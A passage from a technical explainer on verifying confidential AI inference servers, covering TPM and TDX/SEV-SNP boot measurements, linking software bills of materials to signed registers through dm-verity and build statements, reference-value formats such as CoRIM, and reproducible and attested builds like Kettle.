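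- *Some measurements are in other files.* Some systemd tools extend PCRs 11 and 15 after the kernel has started, and the kernel's own file-measuring feature extends PCR 10, sometimes hundreds of times. None of these late measurements appear in the main event log. A verifier who replays only that log gets the wrong values for all three registers.
- *Measurements move.* Up to version 250, systemd's bootloader measured the kernel command line into PCR 8. From version 251 it used PCR 12. A verifier who kept looking in PCR 8 would no longer find it.
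- *The documentation lagged behind the code.* The PCR 8 measurement first shipped in 2016, but systemd's documentation didn't mention it until version 248 in 2021.
- *Some documented measurements didn't happen.* Lacko and Švenda set up Fedora 43 with an encrypted disk and a unified kernel image, a single file containing the kernel, its command line and its initial RAM disk (the small temporary filesystem that the kernel uses first). They expected an entry for the command line in PCR 12 and one for the filesystems in PCR 15, and found neither.

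According to the paper's abstract, inconsistent measurements "prevent reliable remote attestation" on such systems. That seems a little strong for the misplaced entries, since a verifier who knows about the extra files can request and replay them too. Since version 255, systemd has kept its late measurements in a separate log file. The missing entries are more worrying because no other file contains them. The missing PCR 12 entry may be harmless if the command line is inside a file that the machine measures anyway, but a verifier would have to establish that for each setup.

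Like the log, TPMSpy misses code that nobody measures, because it captures only commands sent to the TPM. Lacko and Švenda noticed the two missing entries only because they expected them from the documentation. They didn't try to interpret PCRs 0 to 7, because firmware makers publish too little about what they measure. For Windows, they showed a distinct pattern of use in PCRs 11 to 14 but had no detailed documentation to compare it with.

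### When the host can't be trusted

TPMSpy works because a virtual machine's TPM is often a program on the host, and the hypervisor relays everything that passes between the virtual machine and its TPM. Lacko and Švenda assumed that the host was honest, and suggested a future module that alters measurements in transit to test attestation tools. A malicious host could alter measurements the same way to deceive users. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor takes the first measurement, and the host can't change it.

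AMD's current version of this technology is SEV-SNP. A secure processor, separate from the main cores, measures the virtual machine's memory before the machine starts. *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, from the documentation for QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, describes the steps. The host first issues a command that creates a cryptographic context, including a policy that restricts what the host may do. The host then gives the secure processor the initial memory one region at a time, and the processor encrypts each region and adds it to the launch measurement. A final command completes the launch. At this point, AMD's firmware can check the measurement against an expected digest that the virtual machine's owner supplied in advance.

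The launch measurement depends on the boot firmware, the number of virtual processors, and the processor model, according to *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a customer guide from the cloud provider Onidel. Giving the same software two more virtual processors therefore changes the digest. Customers can calculate the expected digest on their own computers with a tool called sev-snp-measure. Firmware can also keep settings in a separate storage area. QEMU's instructions for the older versions of AMD's technology warn that the secure processor doesn't measure this area, so firmware that relies on it is not secure.

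A launch measurement is complete before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, so it can't record anything that loads later. Intel's TDX, which the example server uses, has run-time registers for that purpose. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes four of them, RTMR0 to RTMR3, and one fixed register, MRTD, for the virtual machine's initial contents. Software inside the virtual machine can extend the run-time registers but can't overwrite them. Linux has exposed all five registers as files since version 6.16, so the example server's Linux 7.0.9 does too.

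On the example server, MRTD covers the OVMF boot firmware. OVMF measures the bootloader into a run-time register before starting it, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the boot continues as it would with a TPM. A verifier can replay the event log against the run-time registers as before.

TDX also depends on the TDX module, Intel software that manages the confidential virtual machines on a host. According to Intel, the program that loads this module checks its signature and records its measurement and security version in hardware registers. A verifier can use these records to reject a machine whose module is out of date.

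Amazon's cloud service, AWS, takes a third approach with Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines that run beside a customer's ordinary one, the "parent instance". AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers:

| Register | What AWS measures |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's image file |
| PCR1 | The kernel and the initial RAM disk |
| PCR2 | The applications |
| PCR3 | The access role assigned to the parent instance |
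| PCR4 | The parent instance's ID |
| PCR8 | The certificate of whoever signed the image file |

Register numbers mean different things here than on a PC, so a verifier has to know which platform produced a report to interpret it. The tool that builds an enclave prints the expected values of PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, so the builder has them before anything runs. The customer calculates PCR3 by hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the role's identifier, which is equivalent to extending an empty register once. If an enclave starts in debug mode, the report shows only zeros for these registers, so an approved image running under a debugger can't produce an approved report.

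The Nitro Hypervisor, which is AWS's own software, signs these reports. They therefore give a user who worries about the cloud company less assurance than a report rooted in another company's chip. AWS also offers a TPM for its ordinary virtual machines, in which PCR0 and PCR1 hold constant values. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that AWS controls the initial boot code and wants to be able to update it safely. A customer therefore can't use those two registers to tell which version of the boot code ran.

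### Adding the kernel to the launch measurement

With AMD's design, a correct launch measurement can still leave the kernel unchecked. Murik and Franke, in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, showed this for "direct boot", in which the host gives the virtual machine a kernel without using a bootloader. The secure processor measures OVMF, the virtual machine's firmware, and the owner approves the result. OVMF then loads the kernel from the host, which can supply a malicious one. The measurement is still correct because the secure processor took it before the kernel was in memory.

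Their solution, direct measured boot, places a small table in the initial memory next to OVMF. The table holds the digests of the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line. For the first version of AMD's technology, leaving out the padding around the table, the measured contents come to

launch digest = H(OVMF ‖ H(kernel) ‖ H(RAM disk) ‖ H(command line))

When OVMF receives the three items from the host, it hashes each one and refuses to continue if a digest differs from the table. The secure processor has to hash only the table, not the large files behind it. Murik and Franke go through three ways in which a host might cheat:

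- The host supplies a bad kernel and puts that kernel's true digest in the table. The launch measurement changes, and the owner notices.
- The host replaces OVMF with a version that skips the comparison. The launch measurement changes again.
- The host fills in the approved digests but supplies the bad kernel anyway. The launch measurement is correct, but the genuine OVMF refuses to load the kernel.

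The secure processor measures the table, as in measured boot, and OVMF blocks anything that doesn't match it, as in Secure Boot. But the accepted list contains three exact digests instead of every program that a company has ever signed, so an attacker couldn't use an old shim with a valid signature.

According to QEMU's *i386/sev*, a note on the code change that brought direct measured boot to SEV-SNP, QEMU fills the rest of the table's page with zeros because SEV-SNP measures memory in whole pages of 4 kilobytes. A verifier has to include those zeros when calculating the expected digest.

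The host can read the kernel, the RAM disk and the command line, so none of them can contain a secret such as a disk password. Changing any of the three, even a single command-line option, also changes the launch measurement, so each kernel update needs a new reference value.

TDX doesn't need the table for this purpose, because OVMF can measure the kernel into a run-time register. With either design, the root filesystem, vLLM and the weights are unmeasured at this stage, unless the command line or the RAM disk contains a digest that they have to match.

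## How is the component list tied to the boot measurement?

The example server's component list includes vLLM 0.22, and its signed registers reflect the digest of a kernel. Neither record shows that this kernel starts that copy of vLLM. A verifier who wants to rely on both needs to know what a machine would report if it booted exactly the listed software. Looking up each event log digest in the SBOM, the simplest approach, rarely works.

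### Why the digests don't match

An SBOM is an unordered list of packages. A boot measurement covers whole images, in the order in which the machine loaded them, plus some of the configuration. For the example server, the two compare roughly like this:

| Item | What the machine records | What an SBOM usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| OVMF firmware | A digest of its memory pages and their addresses | Nothing, unless the list covers firmware |
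| Partition table | A digest of the disk's layout | Nothing |
| Bootloader | Its Authenticode digest | The digest of the file or package |
| Kernel | Its Authenticode digest, if the firmware starts it as a UEFI program | The digest of the file or package |
| Kernel command line | A digest of the text | Nothing |
| RAM disk | A digest of the whole archive | Perhaps the programs inside it |
| vLLM and its libraries | Nothing | Names, versions and package digests |

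The SBOM and the boot log normally list different digests for the bootloader and kernel, though each digest is correct. These components are programs for UEFI, the standard interface between a machine's firmware and its operating system. According to *First-Stage Bootloader*, an article on how Ubuntu starts, UEFI programs use the same file format as Windows programs and carry signatures in Microsoft's Authenticode format, which stores the signature inside the file. A signature can't cover itself, so the Authenticode digest skips the signature, the entry that points to it, and a checksum field that changes when somebody signs the file. The firmware logs this digest, whereas an SBOM tool normally hashes the complete file.

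If a Linux distribution signs the same bootloader again with a new key, the hash in the SBOM changes but the digest in the log does not. The SBOM's author can easily fix this by recording the Authenticode digest as well.

The hash algorithms may differ too. Intel's run-time registers use SHA-384, while the invented SBOM for the example server gives SHA-256 digests, and nobody can convert one into the other without the file. A mismatch can also occur within one machine. *PE/PCR4 verification fails*, a 2026 bug report about the operating system IncusOS, describes an HP desktop whose firmware apparently logs only SHA-1 digests, although the TPM's SHA-256 registers are active. IncusOS needs SHA-256 entries to reproduce PCR 4, so it fails early in the boot.

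The kernel command line poses a different problem because it isn't a component. It can switch off the kernel's protections or tell the kernel to start a different first program, so a verifier wants to know what it contains. But CISA lets authors omit configuration, and most wouldn't think to list one line of text. An author who did list it would also have to know how the machine measures it. According to systemd's manual, the Linux kernel measures its command line into PCR 9, whereas systemd's boot tools use PCR 12. Some programs hash the text with one byte per character and others with two, so the same text can have different digests.

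The manual also describes log entries that don't correspond to any software, such as the partition table and the firmware's handover to the operating system. The most important gap is that the boot log has no entry for vLLM, so vLLM's digest has to reach the registers some other way.

### One digest for a whole disk

That something is usually dm-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel that protects a read-only disk with a tree of hashes. A builder prepares the tree in advance. For an 8 GiB disk with SHA-256 and the usual 4 KiB blocks, it works like this:

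1. The tool divides the disk into 2,097,152 blocks and computes a digest of each one, H(salt ‖ block), where the salt is a fixed value stored with the tree.
2. Each digest is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit in one 4 KiB block. The tool packs the digests into 16,384 new blocks.
3. It hashes those blocks the same way and packs the results into 128 blocks, then hashes those and packs the results into a single block.
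4. The digest of that last block is the *root hash*.

The hash tree takes up about 65 MiB, less than 1% of the disk. Changing one bit of any file changes the digest of its block, then the digest of the tree block above it, and so on up to the root. The 32-byte root hash can therefore be used to check every file on the disk.

When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree upward until it reaches the root or a tree block that it has already checked. On this disk, that takes at most four hashes. If any of them is wrong, the read fails. The server can therefore start without first hashing all eight gigabytes, and if the host replaces a block a month later, the server's next read of that block from the disk will fail.

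The protected disk has to stay read-only. Temporary files, caches and downloaded models must live somewhere else, where the root hash doesn't cover them.

The root hash depends not only on the contents of the files but also on their timestamps, their position on the disk and the salt, which the standard tool picks at random unless the builder sets it. Two disks with identical files will usually have different root hashes, so nobody can calculate a root hash from an SBOM, however complete. To calculate it, a verifier needs a copy of the disk image or instructions for rebuilding it exactly.

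### From a vLLM package to a signed register

Suppose the builder of the example server unpacks the vLLM container onto such a disk. The connection from the SBOM to the processor's signature then has six links:

1. *Package to files.* The SBOM gives the digest of the archive in which vLLM arrives. Python archives of this kind include a file called RECORD, which lists a SHA-256 digest for nearly every other file in the archive. Anyone with the right archive therefore has the right file digests.
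2. *Files to disk image.* The builder installs vLLM and several hundred other components into a disk image D.
3. *Disk image to root hash.* The builder computes the root hash *r* from D and the salt.
4. *Root hash to command line.* The builder adds "roothash=" and the value of *r* to the kernel command line *c*. Programs in the RAM disk read this value and refuse to use a disk that doesn't match it.
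5. *Command line to register.* During the boot, the machine extends the run-time register RTMR2 with H(*c*).
6. *Register to report.* The processor signs the registers together with the verifier's nonce.

A verifier works through these links in the opposite direction. It replays the event log against the signed registers and finds H(*c*). It checks that the command line it received hashes to this value, then reads *r* from the command line. It computes the root hash of its own copy of D and compares it with *r*. If they agree, the verifier can open its copy, hash vLLM's files and compare the hashes with those in RECORD.

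The kernel and the RAM disk also need reference values, because a doctored RAM disk could ignore the root hash and use any other disk.

On the example server, the launch measurement covers only OVMF, so the verifier has to check both the launch measurement and the run-time registers. On an AMD machine with direct measured boot, the command line's digest is in the table next to OVMF. The launch measurement then depends on *r*, and therefore on every file on the disk. Replacing vLLM 0.22 with another version changes the launch measurement.

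All but one of these checks compare two digests. The exception is the comparison between the disk and the SBOM, which the verifier has to make in both directions. Every listed component should be on the disk, and every file on the disk should belong to a listed component. A check that only looked for the listed components would miss a hidden logging service.

Some legitimate files will have no entry either. For example, installing a Python package often creates compiled copies of its source files, and the archive's RECORD has no digests for them. Python normally runs the compiled copy if the source file's size and timestamp match the values stored in that copy, so an attacker could leave every listed vLLM file intact and alter only the compiled copies. To prevent this, the builder can leave those copies out of the image, and a verifier can refuse an image that contains them.

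### Five ways to publish the connection

Few users will download a disk image and examine it before sending a prompt. In practice, somebody else does this work and publishes the result in a form that a program can check. The methods differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust, apart from the makers of the processor:

| Method | What a match proves | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
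| Component hashes matched to log entries | The machine loaded these exact boot files | The SBOM's author, for the names and versions |
| Signed reference manifest | The machine is in a state that the signer expected | The manifest's signer |
| SBOM inside the measured file | The machine loaded a file containing this list | Whoever built the file |
| Signed build statement | The signer attributes the image, SBOM and expected measurement to one build | The build service and whoever holds its key |
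| SBOM digest in the attestation report | Software on the machine supplied this list | That software, which needs a separate check |

**Matching component hashes** works for the few programs that the machine measures individually, provided that the SBOM gives the right kind of digest. The verifier must match on the digest and ignore the description beside it. Ryan Hurst, who has worked on firmware transparency at Google, explains why in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (2026), on his blog Unmitigated Risk. The TPM does not hash the descriptions in an event log, so an attacker can rewrite them, for example to label another program "approved bootloader", without changing the registers.

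**A signed reference manifest** lists the measurements that approved software should produce. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines the PC industry's version. The manufacturer starts an approved machine and saves its event log as a "support" file. A signed "base" file identifies the manufacturer and firmware version and contains the support file's digest, so one signature protects both files. The base file also has an identifier that appears in the event log of the machine being verified, which helps a verifier find the right manifest.

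The manufacturer's files must cover at least PCRs 0 to 7. If a reseller adds a network card that changes PCR 2, the reseller should issue a supplementary manifest with the new value. One format lets each company endorse only the log entries it knows about. Without this format, whoever signs the complete log also takes responsibility for other companies' firmware.

These manifests describe measurements and don't list the libraries inside the firmware. Their base file uses the SWID format, which CISA has dropped for SBOMs, so a verifier with a manifest and a CycloneDX list has to pair them by product name and version, which can be unreliable. Hurst, writing about certified security hardware, gives the example of a bootloader labelled "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03". The label shows that it derives from U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, but not which release the vendor started from or which security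 fixes the vendor later copied in.

**An SBOM inside the measured file** doesn't need to be paired with the measurement separately. A firmware builder can reserve part of the file for a compact SBOM, which the machine measures along with the code. An SBOM stored on a dm-verity disk works the same way. Nobody can swap the list afterwards without changing the measurement, but a careless or dishonest builder can still include a false list.

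The embedded list can't contain the digest of the file it is part of, because writing the digest into the file would change the digest. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which two servers each need the other's reference value. Writing each value into the other server's code changes both values, and correcting them changes them again. Imamura instead gives each program enough information to reconstruct the other's source code, rebuild it and calculate the measurement. An ordinary SBOM can avoid the problem by listing the digests of the parts and leaving the digest of the whole file to a separate document.

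**A signed build statement** can be that separate document. in-toto is an open framework for signed statements about how somebody produced a piece of software, and SLSA defines a standard way to describe a build within such a statement. Each statement has one or more "subjects", which are files identified by their digests. An invented and much shortened statement for the example server might contain:

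```text
subject    example-disk.raw     sha256 71c4...
subject    sbom.cdx.json        sha256 0e9a...
subject    measurements.json    sha256 d25f...
builder    example-build-service
source     example-inference-server, commit 4ab1...
```

The third subject is a file with the expected register values, which the builder can calculate before any machine starts. Imamura writes this calculation as two functions. The build β turns source code *e* into an artifact β(*e*), and the platform's measurement function μ turns the artifact into a digest:

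reference value = μ(β(*e*))

For AWS Nitro Enclaves, μ produces the register values PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. In Imamura's test, building the image from source code and computing these values took about 100 times as long as hashing the source code, and the gap should widen for larger programs. A builder therefore has good reason to compute the values once per release and publish them.

Putting all three files in the same statement lets the verifier detect an SBOM paired with the wrong disk image. If the builder signed each SBOM and disk image separately, an operator could present the SBOM from a release with a patched image decoder alongside the disk image from an older, vulnerable release, and both signatures would be valid. Even with a joint statement, the verifier has to trust the build service, which could sign an SBOM that doesn't describe the image if it were dishonest or compromised.

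**An SBOM digest in the attestation report** is the easiest method to misread, though it looks like the most direct. Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with anything, which leaves room for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte digest of the SBOM. The processor signs the field without checking it, so a malicious server could submit the digest of a flawless SBOM that belongs to different software. If the verifier has already matched the measurements to software that it trusts to report the right list, the field conveniently identifies which SBOM applies. Otherwise, it proves almost nothing about the components.

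For the example server, the joint build statement seems the best choice for everything the builder controls, since one signature covers the disk, the SBOM and the registers. It doesn't help with firmware from another company, for which the verifier needs a manifest from that company.

### A common format for reference values

A server may contain firmware from several companies, and a verifier would rather not write separate software for each company's files. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, propose a common format, CoRIM, through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A CoRIM file is a collection of "tags" in a compact binary encoding, usually with a signature. Three kinds of tag matter here:

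- A *CoMID* tag describes a hardware or firmware module and the measurements it should produce.
- A *CoSWID* tag identifies a piece of software. It is a compact form of SWID, and the IETF has already published it as RFC 9393.
- A *CoTL* tag lists the other tags that are currently in force. If the verifier is missing any tag on the list, it rejects the whole list, which makes it harder to combine old and new tags.

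A CoMID tag can also link a measured part of the machine to one or more CoSWID tags that contain the part's expected measurements. On the example server, the builder could link the boot image to a CoSWID tag that gives the image's name, version and file hashes. Of these formats, this comes closest to a standard way of connecting a component list with a measurement. But most SBOMs are in CycloneDX or SPDX, so someone would have to convert them to CoSWID first.

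Birkholz and colleagues also describe how a verifier should use the file:

1. It checks the signatures and dates on everything it has received and discards whatever fails.
2. It writes down what the machine reports, noting that the machine is the source.
3. It compares those reports with the reference values. Where they match, it notes that the supplier of the reference value agrees.
4. It adds any further facts that the supplier has attached to a matching state.

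Step 4 could help verifiers identify known vulnerabilities. In an example from the draft, a supplier lists a known vulnerability for version 1.0 of a component and records that version 2.0 has none. A verifier that finds version 1.0 in the evidence then gets the vulnerability information from the same file.

The format also lets a supplier give a minimum security version instead of one exact value, so that a routine firmware update doesn't immediately make the manifest useless. Several parties can sign the same file, so an independent auditor could add a signature to the manufacturer's.

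CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. The latest version, draft 12, dates from 1 November 2026 and is in "last call", when the working group collects final objections before sending the document on for approval. In January, an operations reviewer found only minor concerns with draft 09 (Fioccola, 2026, *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*), and the group has issued three versions since.

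CoRIM also needs a "profile" for each hardware family that defines how its measurements fit into the format. These profiles are at an earlier stage. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026), a draft from June, covers Arm's confidential virtual machines. *Intel profile* (2025) is a similar draft for Intel hardware. In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group published rules for expressing its own component manifests in CoRIM.

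### Too few reference values

A format is of little use if nobody publishes data in it. Hurst writes that there has never been a public database of known-good TPM measurements, although almost every business laptop and server has a TPM, and he gives several reasons.

The number of combinations grows quickly. In his example, one server model has three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three RAM disks in use, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid sets of register values. Five such models would have 360. The order of events can also vary between starts, because drivers and devices don't always become ready in the same sequence.

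Replaying the event log greatly reduces this problem, because a verifier that checks each entry separately needs one reference value per component rather than one per combination. One model needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 values, and five models that differ only in their firmware need 15 + 9 = 24 instead of 360. The order of events also stops mattering if the verifier accepts the same entries in any order. According to Hurst, the large attestation services from Intel, Google and Microsoft all check properties of the log rather than final register values. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, describes direct matching as "only useful when the boot chain does not change often".

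A verifier still has to obtain the 24 values, and the log entries for firmware are often unintelligible because they may give only a memory address and a size. Hurst reports that Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under a confidentiality agreement, and that Dell records configuration data in PCR 6 in an undocumented format. An outsider can't recalculate these digests and has to get them from the manufacturer.

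Manufacturers mostly don't provide reference values, because nothing obliges them to. Hurst points to RFC 9683, which states that software suppliers must make reference values available as signed tags, but the IETF published it for information only, not as a standard, and it covers network devices such as routers. Hurst's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026) cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as their main obstacle to adopting confidential computing.

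Organisations that use measured boot anyway tend to start a machine they believe is clean, record its measurements and treat them as the correct reference values. This detects later changes but not malware that was already in the firmware when the machine arrived, because the malware's digest becomes one of the reference values. An outside user also has to trust the operator that the reference values are correct.

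In January 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published its first requirements for what suppliers of business PCs and servers should deliver: a certificate describing the hardware and manifests of expected firmware measurements. The requirements extend an earlier PC specification to servers and individual components. Their publication is not evidence that many suppliers meet them.

A few suppliers already publish useful information. Dasharo, a firmware vendor, documents what its firmware measures so that owners can reconstruct the register values. Google publishes signed reference values for the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, though a match shows only that Google approved the firmware, not which components it contains. Hurst mentions Google's public log of factory images for Pixel phones as an example server manufacturers could follow.

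Tool support for the formats is also uneven. The US National Security Agency's *RIM Tool* can create manifests in the Trusted Computing Group's formats as well as in CoSWID and CoRIM, but the agency's companion verifier can so far process only the Trusted Computing Group's PC manifests.

Hurst wants firmware vendors to sign and publish the measurements of every release, which he thinks would help more than any other change. He also wants Linux distributions to do the same for their kernels and bootloaders, with a public log of all the published values so that outsiders can spot inconsistencies. This requires no new technology, but competing companies would have to cooperate on something few customers have demanded.

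According to Hurst, people who deploy confidential virtual machines run into the same shortage. He makes an exception for enclaves such as AWS's, where one image always gives the same measurement, and calls it "the easy case" when one party controls the whole image. The example server is fairly close to that case. Its builder chooses the kernel, RAM disk, command line and disk, and can publish reference values for all of them independently. If the builder also supplies OVMF, the reference value for OVMF is easy to calculate. If a cloud provider supplies it instead, the user needs the provider's reference value for OVMF and Intel's for the TDX module underneath.

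## How can a verifier know that the list is true?

The builder of the example server can publish a disk image, an SBOM and a set of expected register values that all agree, and still mislead everyone who relies on them. The image may come from different source code than the builder says, or the SBOM may leave out something that is on the disk, and a signature doesn't rule out either problem.

### Repeating the build

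The most direct way to check the image's origin is to rebuild it. If the build is reproducible, the same source and tools always produce the same output, bit for bit. A verifier can then compile the published source, calculate the register values it should produce, and compare them with the server's report, without trusting the original builder. A few skilled people can do this and publish their findings.

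The digests have to match exactly, since they don't show how similar two files are. Ordinary builds of the same source code often fail this test because of trivial differences. Compilers write the date or the name of the working directory into the program, archives record who owned each file, and some tools process files in whatever order the disk returns them.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 deployments that run in protected hardware. Most used Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Only 27 had both source code and a reference measurement (or a released program from which to calculate one). The researchers compiled 25 of those and got the right measurement for seven by following the public instructions. Help from developers brought the total to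 ten, so about 91% of the 115 remained unreproducible.

Developers explained some of the failures. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, gave the right measurement only when the researchers built it in the same directory that Microsoft's build service uses. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, needed Debian 11 with particular compiler flags, although its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04. Each build of the protected versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB creates a new certificate and includes it in the measured files, so no two builds can match.

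None of the three TDX deployments was reproducible, which is discouraging for the example server, though three is a tiny sample. For one of them, Secret Network, the researchers matched the launch measurement and one of the four run-time registers, but they never found out why the other three didn't match.

The choice of build tool seems to matter more than the processor. Bazel, Nix and Yocto pin every dependency to a fixed version. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used one of these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that had no identifiable build system. This may be because developers who already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose them. Most developers don't seem to care much about it, since ten of the 12 SGX developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered it.

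### Why machine learning software is harder

The example server's image contains hundreds of Python packages. *No Snake Oil* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages written purely in Python, which are the easiest kind to rebuild because there is nothing to compile. The attempt used two tools, macaron and oss-rebuild. About two thirds of the rebuilds succeeded, but only 15.4% of macaron's and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published package.

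Many of the differences were harmless. A third tool, daleq4py, ignores differences it can show to be irrelevant, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. This looser comparison is good enough for someone reviewing a package, but it doesn't help a verifier who has to match a measurement.

An image builder can partly get around this by installing the published packages and pinning each one by its digest. Anyone can then reproduce the image from those packages, even if nobody can reproduce the packages from their source. Reproducing the image doesn't check the step from a package's source to its published archive, which is where the LiteLLM attackers put their code.

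Compiled code probably makes that step harder to check. According to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), Python packages with compiled parts match their published versions far less often than pure-Python ones, because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, cites an earlier finding by Benedetti and colleagues that compiled parts don't affect how many packages are irreproducible. The two results may be compatible, because two builds on one researcher's machine share a compiler, while a verifier has to match a published file and needs the publisher's compiler to do it.

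vLLM depends on PyTorch, the machine learning library, which is a difficult case. Ludovic Courtès tried to package it for Guix, a Linux distribution that insists on building from source. He found that it was mainly a large C++ program and that it came with copies of the source code of at least 41 other projects, as reported by jake (2021), in *Courtès*, on the Linux news site LWN. When Guix's two build servers each compiled PyTorch 1.9.0, their outputs differed (Courtès (2021), in *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, gives the comparison). PyTorch has changed a great deal since then, so that particular fault may be gone.

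Closed GPU libraries are harder to verify. PyTorch uses cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, which a contributor to the Debian mailing-list thread *Re* (2023) calls a "non-free blob". Only NVIDIA has the source, so nobody else can rebuild it. Chainguard, which sells rebuilt packages, explains in *This Shit is Hard* that it compiles NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, because its source is public. For other NVIDIA libraries, it instead makes sure that customers get the same versions it used for building and testing.

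So a verifier of the example server can realistically hope for an image reproducible from a fixed set of packages, some of which only their publishers can account for.

### Letting the build machine prove what it did

If the build machine can produce trustworthy evidence of its own work, nobody has to repeat the build. In an attested build, measured software in protected hardware takes in the source, runs the build and has the hardware sign the link between input and output. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, designed such a system and tested it on AWS Nitro Enclaves:

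1. The host starts a fresh enclave from a public image, whose register values anyone can look up.
2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their digest, *CT*, to the Enclave Client.
4. The build runs in the sandbox and reports the digest of its output, *A*.
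5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the enclave's register values together with *CT* and *A*.
6. The builder publishes the signed document alongside the output and enters it in a public log.

A build can run any code that the project's developers put in it, so the sandbox prevents a malicious build script from changing the Enclave Client's record of the source. The Enclave Client also accepts *CT* only once, before the build starts. It doesn't need to protect *A* in the same way, because users compare *A* with the file they receive. A malicious build script can still produce a malicious program, but the script is part of the source that *CT* identifies, so a reviewer can find it.

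In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, intruders on the build server swapped a source file during compilation without changing the source repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their system would have exposed this through a changed register value or a failed attestation. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, the attacker hid a malicious file in a source archive but kept it out of the public repository. An attested build of that archive would have forced the attacker to put the file in the repository, where somebody would still have had to notice it.

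The slowdown looks acceptable. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds. Building nine small programs and two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, took 1 hour 22 minutes normally and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, an increase of 14%. A stricter sandbox called gVisor raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% above normal. The programs included five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible, and none of the projects needed source code changes. For comparison, Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image.

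| | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|
| How a verifier checks the output | Builds it again, or relies on somebody who did | Checks a signature and compares digests |
| Whom the verifier trusts | At least one party who rebuilt it | The hardware maker and the build machine's software |
| Changes to the project | Often extensive, and they need upkeep | Usually fewer than ten lines of build configuration |
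| Closed source | An outsider can't check it | An outsider can check which source digest went in |

*Attestable Audit* (2026) uses the last of these properties for companies that won't show their code. The hardware signs a digest of three values: the digest of the source, the digest of the build settings, and the measurement of the finished program. A customer sees only these values. The customer can't learn anything about secret source code from its digest alone, so the arrangement is useful only if someone the customer trusts has examined the code.

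An attested build also raises the original doubt about the build machine's own software. The machine's image contains the compiler, and a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor into a program built from clean source. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend making the first such image with a reproducible build. They also suggest running the same reproducible build on machines from several chip makers. If all the outputs match, only one of those makers has to be trustworthy, and the user doesn't need to know which.

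### Kettle

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a later system, built by the company Confidential.ai, that carries out that recommendation. Kettle runs each build in a new confidential virtual machine on AMD or Intel hardware. The measurement chain covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial RAM disk, the operating system image and Kettle itself. These stay the same from one build to the next, so each Kettle release has a stable measurement, which anyone can confirm by rebuilding the release from public source.

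Before the build, Kettle computes digests of the source commit, the lockfile (a file that fixes the version and digest of every dependency), each dependency and the compiler tools. It arranges them in a hash tree like the one dm-verity uses, so that a single root digest covers all the inputs. The builder can later prove that the inputs included a particular dependency without revealing the others.

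After the build, Kettle writes a provenance document in the in-toto and SLSA formats. It contains the inputs, the root digest and the digest of every output file. Kettle then fills in the 64 free bytes of the processor's report:

report data = SHA-256(provenance document) ‖ nonce

The launch measurement in the same report shows that a known release of Kettle was running when the machine filled in this field. The digest in the field is therefore stronger evidence than it would be on an ordinary server, where it would prove little by itself.

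A verifier makes three checks. The report must carry a valid signature from genuine hardware, an accepted Kettle measurement and the right nonce. The digest of the provenance document must match the one in the report. The digest of the file that the verifier received must match the one in the provenance document. For the example server, that file would be the disk image, whose root hash is already in the signed registers. The verifier can therefore trace the running server back to a source commit without compiling anything.

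Unlike the earlier design, Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, so the project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that writes the provenance. Arko and Asad list the sandbox as future work, along with limits on system calls and a kernel-level block on network access after the inputs have loaded. They write that the cryptographic chain holds without the limits and the network block. That is true of the signatures, but a malicious dependency that took control of the machine during the build could presumably write a false provenance document, and the hardware would sign its digest. This is a realistic risk for a model server because Python packages can run their own code while being built.

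Arko and Asad give no timings, which leaves the measurements on AWS as the best guide to cost.

### A standard for build machines

SLSA, whose provenance format Kettle uses, grades build services so that customers of a commercial service can ask for a level instead of studying the service's design. In SLSA's *Build* track, level 1 requires provenance, level 2 requires the build service to sign it, and level 3 requires a service hardened against tampering during the build. At all three levels, customers still have to trust the machine that the build service runs on.

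SLSA's *Build Environment track* is an attempt to fill that gap by applying measured boot to the build machine:

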